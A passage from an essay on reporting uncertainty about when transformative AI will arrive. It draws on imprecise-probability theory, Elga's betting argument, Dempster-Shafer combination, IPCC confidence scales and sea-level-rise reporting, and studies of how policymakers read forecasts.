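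However, the width of a range doesn't reliably show how much evidence there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one who says that a coin favours heads and one who says it favours tails. Their testimony adds evidence, but the range stays wide because they disagree. The range for AI arrival dates is wide partly because the evidence conflicts in the same way.

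DiGiovanni objects to simply averaging the distributions because people are often as unsure about the weights as they were about the original question. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how the analyst describes the problem. Suppose an analyst knows only that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.5 to 7 months. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it is below 5.25 months. But the analyst could just as well describe the same trend as 1.7 to 3.4 doublings a year, and if every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance of a doubling time below 5.25 months is about 67%.

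Averaging forecasts can also make events look related when every forecaster considers them unrelated. Suppose one adviser gives each of two events a one in three chance, another gives each a two in three chance, and both consider the events unrelated. The first adviser puts the chance of both events happening at 1/9 and the second puts it at 4/9, so the average is 5/18, or about 28%. But the average probability of each event is 50%, and if the events were unrelated, both would happen only 25% of the time. The average therefore implies that each event is more likely if the other happens, which both advisers deny. Keeping the two forecasts as a set avoids this problem.

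A more practical objection is that superforecasters' exact estimates in geopolitics do much better than chance, so giving only wide ranges would probably lose useful information. DiGiovanni accepts this but points out that nobody has tested such forecasters on the distant future, and that success in geopolitics doesn't justify unlimited precision. His reply is weaker for the next few years of AI progress, where forecasters do get feedback, than for the 2050s. A briefer should therefore usually build a p-box for AI from forecasters' exact numbers, and shouldn't ask the forecasters to be vague.

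### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) begins with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. An exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems absurd, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems much more reasonable. But Elga argues that people who hold such ranges have no good way to decide what to do.

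His argument uses a pair of bets. To apply it to AI, let the event be the arrival of transformative AI by the end of 2035, to which the three forecasters give probabilities from 16% to 70%. With Bet A, the customer loses £10 if the event happens and wins £15 if it doesn't. With Bet B, the customer wins £15 if the event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker offers Bet A and then immediately offers Bet B. The customer knows in advance that both bets will be offered, cares only about money and learns nothing new between the offers.

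If the probability is *p*, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* pounds on average, so it is attractive when *p* is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 pounds, so it is attractive when *p* is above 40%. Given a range of 16% to 70%, the customer could reasonably refuse Bet A, because *p* might be 70%, and then refuse Bet B, because *p* might be 16%. But accepting both would have won £5 whatever happened.

Ministers can make the same mistake. A minister might reject wage insurance because AI could come too late to justify it, and then reject a long training programme because AI could come too soon, even if adopting both would leave the country better off whether AI came early or late.

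Elga considers several rules that might prevent this:

- **Use the middle of the range.** This makes the customer accept at least one bet, but only by bringing back an exact number. If the evidence about the bag doesn't justify a probability of exactly 45%, it can't justify paying exactly £45 for a ticket that pays £100 if the next object is toothpaste.
- **Narrow the range after each choice.** Refusing Bet A would commit the customer to a probability of at least 60%, which makes Bet B attractive. But by the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make people more confident of rain.
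- **Judge the whole plan or sequence.** The customer may refuse either bet alone, but not both. Elga objects that once Bet A has gone, accepting or refusing Bet B has the same consequences as if Bet A had never existed. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument does not rule out one rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst-case average across one's range of probabilities. Under this rule, a customer who refuses Bet A will also refuse Bet B, which is then worth −£6 at worst, and will end up with nothing. Bet A alone is worth −£2.50 at worst, but both bets together guarantee £5, so a customer who thinks ahead accepts both. Elga notes, however, that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler makes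 a similar reply to Elga's original argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*.

*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also argues that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it even defends rules that allow someone to refuse both bets. In the comments on *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 forum post named after Elga's paper, one reader offers a simpler answer. Accepting Bet A rules out the worst combination and refusing it doesn't, so someone with no other decisive reason should accept it. When the poster objects that imprecise beliefs are supposed to leave Bet A optional, the reader replies that it is optional only when nobody is going to offer Bet B.

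The last reply is the most useful one for a government, which can consider wage insurance and training together instead of one after the other. Taken together, Elga's bets are worth £5 whatever the probability, so the imprecision no longer matters.

Elga's argument is also compatible with using a p-box to report what several people think. He allows that more than one exact probability may be reasonable on the same evidence. Ames, Burke and Cole could all be rational by his standard, and a briefer who reports that their probabilities range from 6% to 50% isn't claiming to believe the range personally. Bounds are therefore easier to defend in a briefing than in a theory of rational belief.

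### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can widen a probability range, an effect philosophers call dilation, though a minister who funds more research will probably expect a narrower range next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains dilation with a puzzle by Roger White that can also be posed about AI.

Someone who knows whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030 takes a fair coin, writes the true answer ("yes" or "no") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the usual markings. Before the toss, everyone agrees that the chance of heads is 50%. The coin lands with "yes" facing up. That side is heads exactly when "yes" is the true answer, so the chance of heads is now the same as the chance that AI arrives by 2030. For anyone whose belief about AI is a range from 6% to 50%, seeing the toss changes the probability of heads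 from exactly 50% to that whole range.

In White's own version, people know nothing about the statement on the coin, so their range for heads becomes 0% to 100% whichever side lands up. White thinks this is a sign that something has gone wrong, because people who know in advance that they will end up with this range should already have it.

The best reply is to imagine the committee, whose three forecasters all start with a 50% chance of heads. After seeing "yes", Ames stays at 50%, Burke moves to 20% and Cole to 6%. The wider range is not a mistake, because each has reasoned correctly from a different view of AI. Even in White's version, where the outer limits are the same whichever side lands up, the side still matters. A committee member who considers heads likely after seeing "yes" would consider it unlikely after seeing "no".

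Evidence about AI can often divide forecasters who previously agreed, because its meaning depends on the question in dispute. For example, OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss gave forecasters more reason to move to earlier dates if they saw a lasting speed-up than if they saw a backlog clearing.

A range can widen even when everyone agrees on what the evidence means. Suppose that some development is three times as likely if transformative AI is coming by the end of 2030 as it is otherwise. If the development occurs, each forecaster should triple their odds that transformative AI will arrive by then. Cole's probability rises from 6% to 16%, Burke's from 20% to 43% and Ames's from 50% to 75%. The gap between the highest and lowest grows from 44 percentage points to 59.

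Dilation is a drawback of using bounds. With exact probabilities, free information never makes decisions worse on average, but dilation weakens that guarantee. A briefer who promises that another year of study will narrow the range may turn out to be wrong.

The opposite problem arises if the briefer starts with a range of 0% to 100%. Someone certain that AI will arrive by 2030 stays certain after seeing ordinary evidence, and so does someone certain that it won't, so a range that includes both extremes never changes. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a natural result of assuming complete ignorance, but it makes the range useless for tracking a technology. The briefer has to leave out the most extreme views and needs a reason for doing so.

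### Where the ends of the range come from

DiGiovanni argues that giving a range requires fewer arbitrary choices than giving a single number. He admits that the ends of the range are still partly arbitrary, and if a belief is too vague for one exact number, choosing two may seem even worse. He answers that any formal model requires some arbitrary choices.

I would be wrong to treat that as settling the matter for a briefing, where a single person can determine an end.

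A briefer can make the range dramatically wide or reassuringly narrow by choosing which forecasters to ask. Without Cole, the lower bound for 2030 rises from 6% to 20%, while the average rises only from 25% to 35%. If Cole stays and a fourth forecaster says 1%, the lower bound falls from 6% to 1%, while the average falls only from 25% to 19%.

The briefer should therefore decide whose forecasts to include before seeing the numbers, and state the rule next to the range. It makes sense to include all of them if there are only three, but the full range across hundreds would run from almost 0% to almost 100%, so the briefer might report the middle half. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, that was 1% to 60% for 2048. DiGiovanni would also exclude some views on their merits. In the *AI 2027* discussion, he said he had reason to consider 2060 unreasonable as a median for AGI, which would rule out a forecaster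 like Cole if Cole were forecasting the same event. That may be a fair judgement, but a briefer who relies on it should tell the minister.

Some ranges come from arithmetic and need no such judgement. Suppose an adviser gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035, and a 70% chance that employers will by then have reorganised enough to use it. Wage insurance is needed only if both happen. If the adviser doesn't know how the two are related, the chance of both could be anywhere from 30% (60% + 70% − 100%) to 60%. Assuming they are unrelated would give 42%, but the adviser has no evidence that they are. The bounds are easy to defend because anyone who accepts the two starting numbers must also accept the bounds.

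Another possible source of bounds is the difference between people's answers to differently worded questions. AI Impacts, for example, got earlier dates when it asked for years than when it asked for probabilities. The forum essay *Imprecise Probability I* notes that most people treat this pattern as a failure of rationality, but suggests that imprecise beliefs could explain it. If so, the 30% and 50% that the two groups gave for machines doing every task within 20 years might both belong in the range. But the gap could also be an ordinary effect of wording, and it doesn't show how much further the range should extend.

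Bounds are also hard to score. A good scoring rule for exact probabilities gives forecasters the best expected result only if they report what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem to show that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A forecaster who always says "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong, and there is no perfect scoring rule to discourage this. The briefer can partly solve the problem by recording the exact forecasts behind each bound, since anyone can score those later.

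### Separating evidence from ignorance

A range of probabilities doesn't show whether a low number reflects strong evidence against an event or a lack of evidence for it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes about AI catastrophes, so applying his method to arrival dates is an extension.

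Lohn asks readers to imagine rolling a six-sided die after seeing only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls the Belief. The two blank sides are ruled out, which leaves four that could have a star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might notice that a third of the visible sides have stars and say 1/3.

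Lohn records this as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for the event (*C*, since his event is a catastrophe), the evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is 1 − *N*, which covers everything the evidence doesn't rule out.

These numbers can help identify what people disagree about. In one study, a group worried about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe and how much they think they don't know. Nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs, so this is only a possibility, and their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

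### Combining two experts

Lohn then combines the estimates of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent pure ignorance, meaning that neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief rises to 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

If the 0.85 and 0.80 are evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly conflict. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement that there will be a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement that there won't. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest to sum to 1, so Belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4.2%.

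Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30% and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

| Meaning of the experts' remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
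| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two experts can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming. He also warns against always treating Belief and Plausibility as bounds on a probability. For example, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's own figure, because it treats the two experts' doubts as independent evidence that reinforces each other.

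That would be a serious mistake with Ames, Burke and Cole, who have read the same papers. Their probabilities for 2030 are 50%, 20% and 6%. If the remainder of each counts as evidence against, Dempster's rule gives 1.6%, far below even Cole's 6%. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's probability to a power that reflects the expert's weight, then multiplies the results. With equal weights it gives about 20%, fairly close to the ordinary average of 25%.

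### Turning the three numbers back into a probability

In a footnote, Lohn converts his three numbers into a probability with the formula *C* / (*C* + *N*), which ignores *I* and so assumes that the hidden sides have the same share of stars as the visible ones. For the die this gives 1/3. The footnote also describes ignorance as equivalent to assuming even odds, but if each hidden side had an even chance of a star, the probability would be *C* + *I*/2 = 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

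The difference between 33% and 42% is small, but the gap between the two methods grows as the expert knows less. One of Lohn's examples is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], for an expert who knows almost nothing. His formula gives 25%, while splitting the ignorance evenly gives almost 50%. The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in evidence here. Swapping the 0.001 and the 0.003 would raise its answer from 25% to 75%, although the expert would still know almost nothing.

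The same problem would affect arrival dates. Suppose a briefer treats the forecasters' 6% and 50% for 2030 as Belief and Plausibility, which gives [0.06, 0.50, 0.44]. Lohn's formula turns this into 11%, and an even split turns it into 28%. With a threshold of 20%, the minister would reject the measure at 11% and approve it at 28%. Neither conversion adds evidence, so a briefer who has the original forecasts should leave the range as it is.

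Lohn's practical advice is better than his arithmetic. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the event. He admits that experts may answer these questions less accurately, because they have more practice with probabilities. But the answers could help a minister who has heard "between 6% and 50%". Cole might have strong evidence of an obstacle that will hold AI back until the 2040s, or might have seen nothing convincing in favour of 2030. In the first case, the minister could ask Ames about the obstacle.

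## Reporting the strength of the evidence, as climate assessments do

Climate scientists already rate the strength of the evidence on a separate scale from the probability, as Lohn recommends. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains four pages of rules for doing so. A briefer can use the same method for AI dates. A briefer can also learn from the method's failures, because there is a record of how readers understood the IPCC's projections of sea-level rise.

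### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors first rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

The authors use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. This step has no formula, and two teams could reasonably reach different levels from the same ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors should report only the ratings, without a confidence level. They should include findings of low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they included them.

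The IPCC rates confidence separately from probability, for which it has a likelihood scale. A physicist can have very high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a gambler can give a horse a 90% chance with only a stranger's tip as evidence.

| IPCC term | Probability | Forecast for transformative AI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | |
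| Very likely | 90–100% | |
| Likely | 66–100% | |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Ames (50%) |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Burke (20%) |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Cole (6%) |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | |

The terms overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a narrower range or a full distribution when they know enough. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. A briefer who used the phrase for 2030 because they couldn't choose between Ames and Cole would be presenting Ames's forecast as everyone's.

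If an IPCC finding has a likelihood but no confidence level, readers can infer that confidence is high or very high. In an IPCC report, "a 25% chance by the end of 2030" would therefore imply solid evidence for the 25%. The evidence for an average of Ames, Burke and Cole is much weaker.

### The ladder from A to F

The guidance also has a ladder with six rungs, which matches the precision of a finding to what its authors know.

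| Rung | What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or nobody understands or can measure what determines it | Ratings of evidence and agreement, but no confidence level; the factors that govern the quantity and the key indicators |
| B | Its direction, but not its size | Confidence if possible, and how far they rule out the opposite direction |
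| C | Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, and the assumptions behind the estimate |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence; what determines the two ends |
| E | The probability of an event | That probability, provided confidence is high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution, or a set of them | The distributions, including their extremes, provided confidence is high or very high |

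At every level, authors also write a "traceable account" in the main text that describes the evidence, the degree of agreement, how they reconciled conflicting results, and what they assumed. Anyone who doubts a one-line finding in the summary can then look up the reasons for it.

Some of the other advice suits a small briefing team. Groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussion. They also recommend rating the two halves of an "if" statement separately. An adviser may be fairly confident that progress would speed up if AI took over AI research, but much less confident about when that will happen, and a single rating would hide the difference.

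### Criticism of the scales

The IPCC is working on its seventh assessment and appears to be keeping the 2010 rules. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop still cited the 2010 note as the source for confidence statements, although the IPCC had not formally endorsed this briefing. According to the IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025), one aim of the workshop was to find out how systematic reviews, which find and appraise the studies on a question by explicit rules, could strengthen the IPCC's uncertainty assessments. The organisers had wanted recommendations before the authors first met, because changes are harder to apply once work has begun. But the workshop was held four months late, and in August IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of the physical science report to expert review. A major revision of the rules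 in time for this assessment now looks unlikely.

*Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) notes that critics thought the framework was applied inconsistently in the IPCC's fifth assessment, and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. It also found that three later IPCC reports continued an earlier trend towards using many more confidence terms. In Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a critic of an IPCC summary objected to general statements that end in "(high confidence)", because the label seems to mean only "we think that". The complaint is fair when the label stands alone. The traceable account is supposed to supply the reasons, but few ministers will look for it in a chapter hundreds of pages away.

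Medical researchers use a stricter method, GRADE, which checks a body of evidence for five weaknesses: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx argue that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of health science standards. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing confidence ratings on systematic reviews and giving a clear reason for each rating. Mastrandrea, who led the work on the 2010 note, is a co-author.

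The GRADE list is useful for AI evidence too. For example, OpenAI's estimate of how many delegated tasks its agents complete has a risk of bias because the company measured its own product. The evidence is also indirect, because success at delegated tasks may not carry over to whole research projects. And a company can choose which results to release, which is a form of publication bias. A briefer who gives these reasons for calling the evidence "medium" tells the minister more than the word alone would.

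### How the IPCC reported sea-level rise

Scientists understand some causes of sea-level rise well, such as the expansion of water as it warms, but others poorly. The West Antarctic Ice Sheet is the hardest to predict. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, and floating shelves of ice hold it in place. In 1978 the scientist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the shelves, and said there was no way of knowing whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

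Kopp and colleagues describe how the IPCC handled this problem. Its first three assessments, from 1990 to 2001, left rapid ice loss out of their projection tables and described a large Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise this century as unlikely. They treated the danger as improbable, though nobody could estimate its probability.

By the 2007 assessment, scientists had observed changes in the ice that their models couldn't explain. The IPCC concluded that it couldn't say how likely the ice was to flow faster, so it gave no best estimate or likely range for sea-level rise. Instead, it published the middle 90% of the model results and described them as such. It estimated that faster ice flow could add up to 17 centimetres by the end of the century under the highest emissions, but left this out of the totals. In the table for policymakers, the IPCC noted in a column heading that the figures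 excluded rapid changes in ice flow.

Some observers called the refusal to give a likely range courageous. Others expected confusion, because the totals included only some of the ice sheets' effects. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have based their plans entirely on the partial figures, though they don't name any. More sophisticated users noticed the gap. A 2009 British assessment, for example, developed its own high-end scenario for contingency planning and compared it with the IPCC's projections plus the extra ice.

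In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range for sea-level rise. It started with the middle 90% of the model results, but judged that the models could be wrong in ways their spread didn't show, so it gave the range only about a 66% chance of containing the true figure. A footnote to the summary table mentioned this adjustment. The IPCC also cautioned that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea further, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

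Kopp and colleagues checked five regional assessments that relied on these numbers and had no IPCC author on the team. Four treated the range as having a 90% probability. The fifth used the IPCC's official definition of "likely", which is at least 66%. None used the intended meaning, "about 66%". If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two sides, reading 66% as 90% lowers the apparent chance of sea-level rise above the range from 17% to 5%, which could lead a coastal town to build its sea wall too low.

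The assessments made little better use of the IPCC's caveat. Four of the five considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the caveat as its reason. Five is a small sample, but these readers were specialists whose job was to interpret the numbers. A minister with ten minutes for a briefing on AI is more likely to misread a "likely range" of dates, so the briefer should print the range's probability beside it as a percentage.

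American states and cities then tried other formats. Maryland's experts put their better-supported projections in the main table and the higher, less certain ones in the text below. An early draft had tables for both, but some authors worried that readers would trust them equally. New Jersey's experts combined several sets of projections in a p-box, the pair of bounds described above for AI dates, but printed only the resulting numbers.

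The 2021 assessment used two p-boxes. The first combined projections from two large groups of ice-sheet models, and the authors had medium confidence in it. The second, wider p-box added a survey of ice-sheet experts and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The authors had low confidence in it and gave its range without a likelihood term. They put both sets of projections in the main figures and tables so that anyone using the first would also see the second.

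The assessment rated the evidence about the ice cliffs as limited and the agreement as low. Under the 2010 rules, it should have given only those two ratings, without adding "low confidence". I think bending the rule was right, because coastal planners learned from the low-confidence range about a danger that the better-supported range left out.

The IPCC's wording for policymakers was less successful. A dashed line in its summary shows a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which faster ice loss adds more than a metre to sea level rise by 2100. The IPCC defines "low-likelihood" to include outcomes whose probability is "not well known", but anyone who hasn't read the definition will think the scientists consider this outcome improbable. A briefer should avoid the phrase for an early arrival of transformative AI, which Ames thinks is as likely as not by the end of 2030.

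The 2021 team also showed when the sea might pass certain heights, such as half a metre or two metres, as well as how high it might be in a given year. This helps a planner whose flood barrier fails at a particular height. AI timelines involve the same kind of uncertainty about timing.

Nobody yet knows whether the 2021 format prevents the old misreadings. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge this, and they aren't neutral judges, since many of them helped write the IPCC's sea-level chapters.

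### Placing AI forecasts on the ladder

A briefing on AI contains claims of very different strength. This is roughly where some of them stood in December 2026:

| Claim | Rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI models complete longer tasks than they did a year ago | None needed | The evidence is overwhelming, so the briefer can state this as a fact |
| In a year, some model will complete longer tasks than any model can now | E (very likely) | Even at the slower of METR's two rates, the time horizon would more than triple |
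| The time horizon has been doubling every 3.5 to 7 months | D | METR has measured the trend, but the rate depends on which years the analyst includes |
| The time horizon will grow between threefold and elevenfold in the next year | C | This assumes that progress continues at a rate within that range |
| AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies | B | Estimates range from 1.04 to 4 times as fast, although one trial found no gain among expert programmers |
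| The date when transformative AI will arrive | A | Nobody knows how capable AI must be, and forecasters read the same evidence in opposite ways |

The arrival date doesn't belong on rung F, because the guidance requires high confidence in the distribution. Ames, Burke and Cole have each supplied a full distribution, and the guidance accepts distributions from a formal survey of experts. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date by which arrival had even odds differed by 69 years depending on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations, so nobody should have high confidence in either date.

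On rung A, the briefer explains what the date depends on and which developments to watch. This is useful, but a minister who hears no probability will probably supply one, as readers of climate scenarios did. The 2021 sea-level projections suggest a way round the problem: print the numbers, say how weak the evidence is, and leave out the likelihood terms. A finding about transformative AI could then read:

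> Our three forecasters put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at between 6% and 50%. The evidence is limited and the forecasters disagree about what it means, so the true chance could lie outside this range.

"The true chance" is a slightly awkward phrase for an event that will happen only once, but most readers will understand it. Plain sentences are also safer than the label "low confidence", which a minister could easily hear as "this probably won't happen". The traceable account would go in an annex:

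> We use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. We considered measured trends in the tasks AI can complete, AI companies' reports on their own research, and forecasters' judgement. The trends are well measured, but they don't show how capable AI must be to become transformative. Outsiders cannot check most of the companies' figures. Ames, Burke and Cole read the same papers and wrote down their probabilities before discussing them. Ames (50%) thinks AI has begun to speed up AI research and that each generation of models will help to build the next. Burke (20%) and Cole (6%) doubt that success at short tasks will soon lead to success at whole research projects. All three assume that no government pauses AI development. We give the full range because we had only three forecasts and found no clear error in any of them.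 We would raise the lower figure if AI agents completed several original research projects without help, and reduce the upper one if their progress on long tasks stalled for a year. This assessment dates from December 2026.

An official who disagrees with the finding can now see where to object. But some of the best evidence is confidential, which weakens the account in a way climate scientists rarely face. For example, a briefer who relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic can't trace it all the way back to the underlying evidence.

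### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has had to an IPCC assessment. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February with guidance from more than 100 experts. In the foreword, the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says the team used the OECD's scenarios and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes.

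The executive summary describes the pace of progress to 2030 as uncertain but says that current trends are "consistent with continued improvement". It calls three outcomes "plausible". Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because developers run short of data or energy. It could also continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research.

By the IPCC's standards, the passage is a reasonable start on rung A because it identifies some of the factors that will determine the pace. But it doesn't rate the evidence or agreement behind any of the three outcomes, so a minister can't tell whether experts consider a plateau about as likely as an acceleration or much less likely. "Consistent with continued improvement" is also weaker than it sounds, because a rising trend is equally consistent with a plateau that starts next year.

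The team could have added ratings in a few words, writing that AI's abilities had continued to improve (robust evidence, high agreement) and that AI might soon speed up its own development (limited evidence, low agreement). These ratings are only illustrative, and the second would need revisiting given the evidence from autumn 2026.

Bengio and colleagues explain why weak evidence isn't a reason to wait. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A minister who sees a low evidence rating in a briefing should therefore ask which measures are worth taking on weak evidence.

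The report also shows how quickly such a document goes out of date. In February it reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May METR reported that a model could complete 3.1-hour tasks with 80% reliability. If the two figures use a similar standard, the first was too low by a factor of about six within three months. The writers had already had this problem with the first edition, and in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, they announced shorter updates between editions.

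### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate scientists have much better models than AI forecasters do. They attribute about 41% of the sea-level rise from 1900 to 2018 to melting glaciers, 38% to the expansion of warming water and 29% to the polar ice sheets, with changes in the water stored on land offsetting about 8%. If a model gets one of these wrong, they can find out which one. Nobody can divide the past decade of AI progress among its causes nearly as precisely, and no law of physics determines how much more progress would transform an economy.

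Climate scientists also have a shared measure. A metre of sea-level rise means the same to every research group and will mean the same in 2100. AI researchers use time horizons, benchmark scores and pretraining loss, which sometimes support different conclusions about whether progress has sped up. Forecasters also disagree about what counts as the arrival of AI. A rating of "high agreement" means little if the experts were thinking of different events, so a briefer has to check their definitions before counting them as agreeing.

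Sea-level projections are also fairly close together for the next few decades and spread out later in the century, whereas AI probabilities are furthest apart, in relative terms, in the near term. Ames's and Cole's probabilities differ by a factor of 8 for 2030 but only 1.3 for 2100. A coastal planner can often act on the well-understood decades first and leave the rest for later, but a minister deciding on an AI inspectorate has to act in the period that forecasters disagree about most.

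The IPCC, established in 1988, requires its authors to answer every comment from outside reviewers, and 195 governments approve its summaries line by line. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a counterpart for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. CADE (2026) reports that the panel's 40 members serve independently of governments and companies. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel could adopt the IPCC's scales, or improve on them, before its own practices are established.

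An AI assessment shouldn't adopt the IPCC's timetable, because an IPCC report takes three to four years to produce. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold in three years. If it doubled every three and a half months, it would grow more than a thousandfold. Many of the ratings would be obsolete before governments approved them.

The study of collapsing ice cliffs is the part of climate science that most resembles AI forecasting, with few models, little evidence and a lot of disagreement. But ice-cliff researchers can compare their results with sea levels in earlier warm periods, and the IPCC could print the uncertain range next to a better-supported one. AI forecasters have no better-supported range of arrival dates, so the best-supported information a briefer can put beside "between 6% and 50%" is an account of what AI can already do.

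## Checking how decision makers will read the statement

Decision makers can misread even a carefully stated forecast. Some regional planners, for example, took the IPCC's 66% range for sea-level rise to be a 90% range. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people interpret probabilities, ranges and words such as "likely", but many of their subjects were members of the public, who are easier to recruit than officials. The few experiments that used officials are the best guide to how a minister will use an AI forecast.

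### Officials who kept their own view

At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. About half were negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation. The interviewers first asked each policymaker how likely warming in 2100 was to be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or above 4°C. They then showed the policymakers predictions from 30 climate models for one path of future emissions, and asked for the four probabilities again, assuming that path.

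Everyone saw a box that covered the middle 90% of the model results, with a line at the average. A randomly chosen third of the policymakers saw nothing else. Another third also saw a dot for each model whose result fell outside the box, and the last third saw a dot for every model.

The models' forecasts influenced the policymakers less than their own earlier opinions did. About 19% adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% didn't change their answers. On a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the policymakers' first answers were on average 0.41 from the models' forecasts. Their second answers were on average 0.32 from the forecasts and 0.21 from their first answers.

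If ministers treat AI forecasts in the same way, two of them can leave the same briefing with very different estimates. Suppose both hear that the combined forecast puts the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at 25%, and both give this less weight than their own estimate. A minister who began at 5% will end below 15%, and one who began at 60% will end above 42%. If both support a measure only when they think the chance is at least 20%, the first will reject it and the second will approve it.

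Seeing every model helped policymakers a little. For each temperature range, Bosetti and colleagues checked whether a policymaker's second answer was closer to the models than the first. Showing a dot for every model raised the probability of this by 0.16 to 0.19, while showing dots for only the outlying models made no difference. The benefit is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant on other measures, such as the overall distance from the models. It was also smaller, at 0.12 to 0.13, in the raw answers, which Bosetti and colleagues had rescaled because only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%. Ministers may also struggle with a full distribution of AI arrival dates.

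The same experiment gave a different result with European MBA students preparing for a simulated climate negotiation (140 students according to the main text, 113 according to the methods section). They started from similar opinions but moved further towards the models, and the format had no significant effect on them. A briefer who had tested the three formats on students would have concluded that the choice of format didn't matter.

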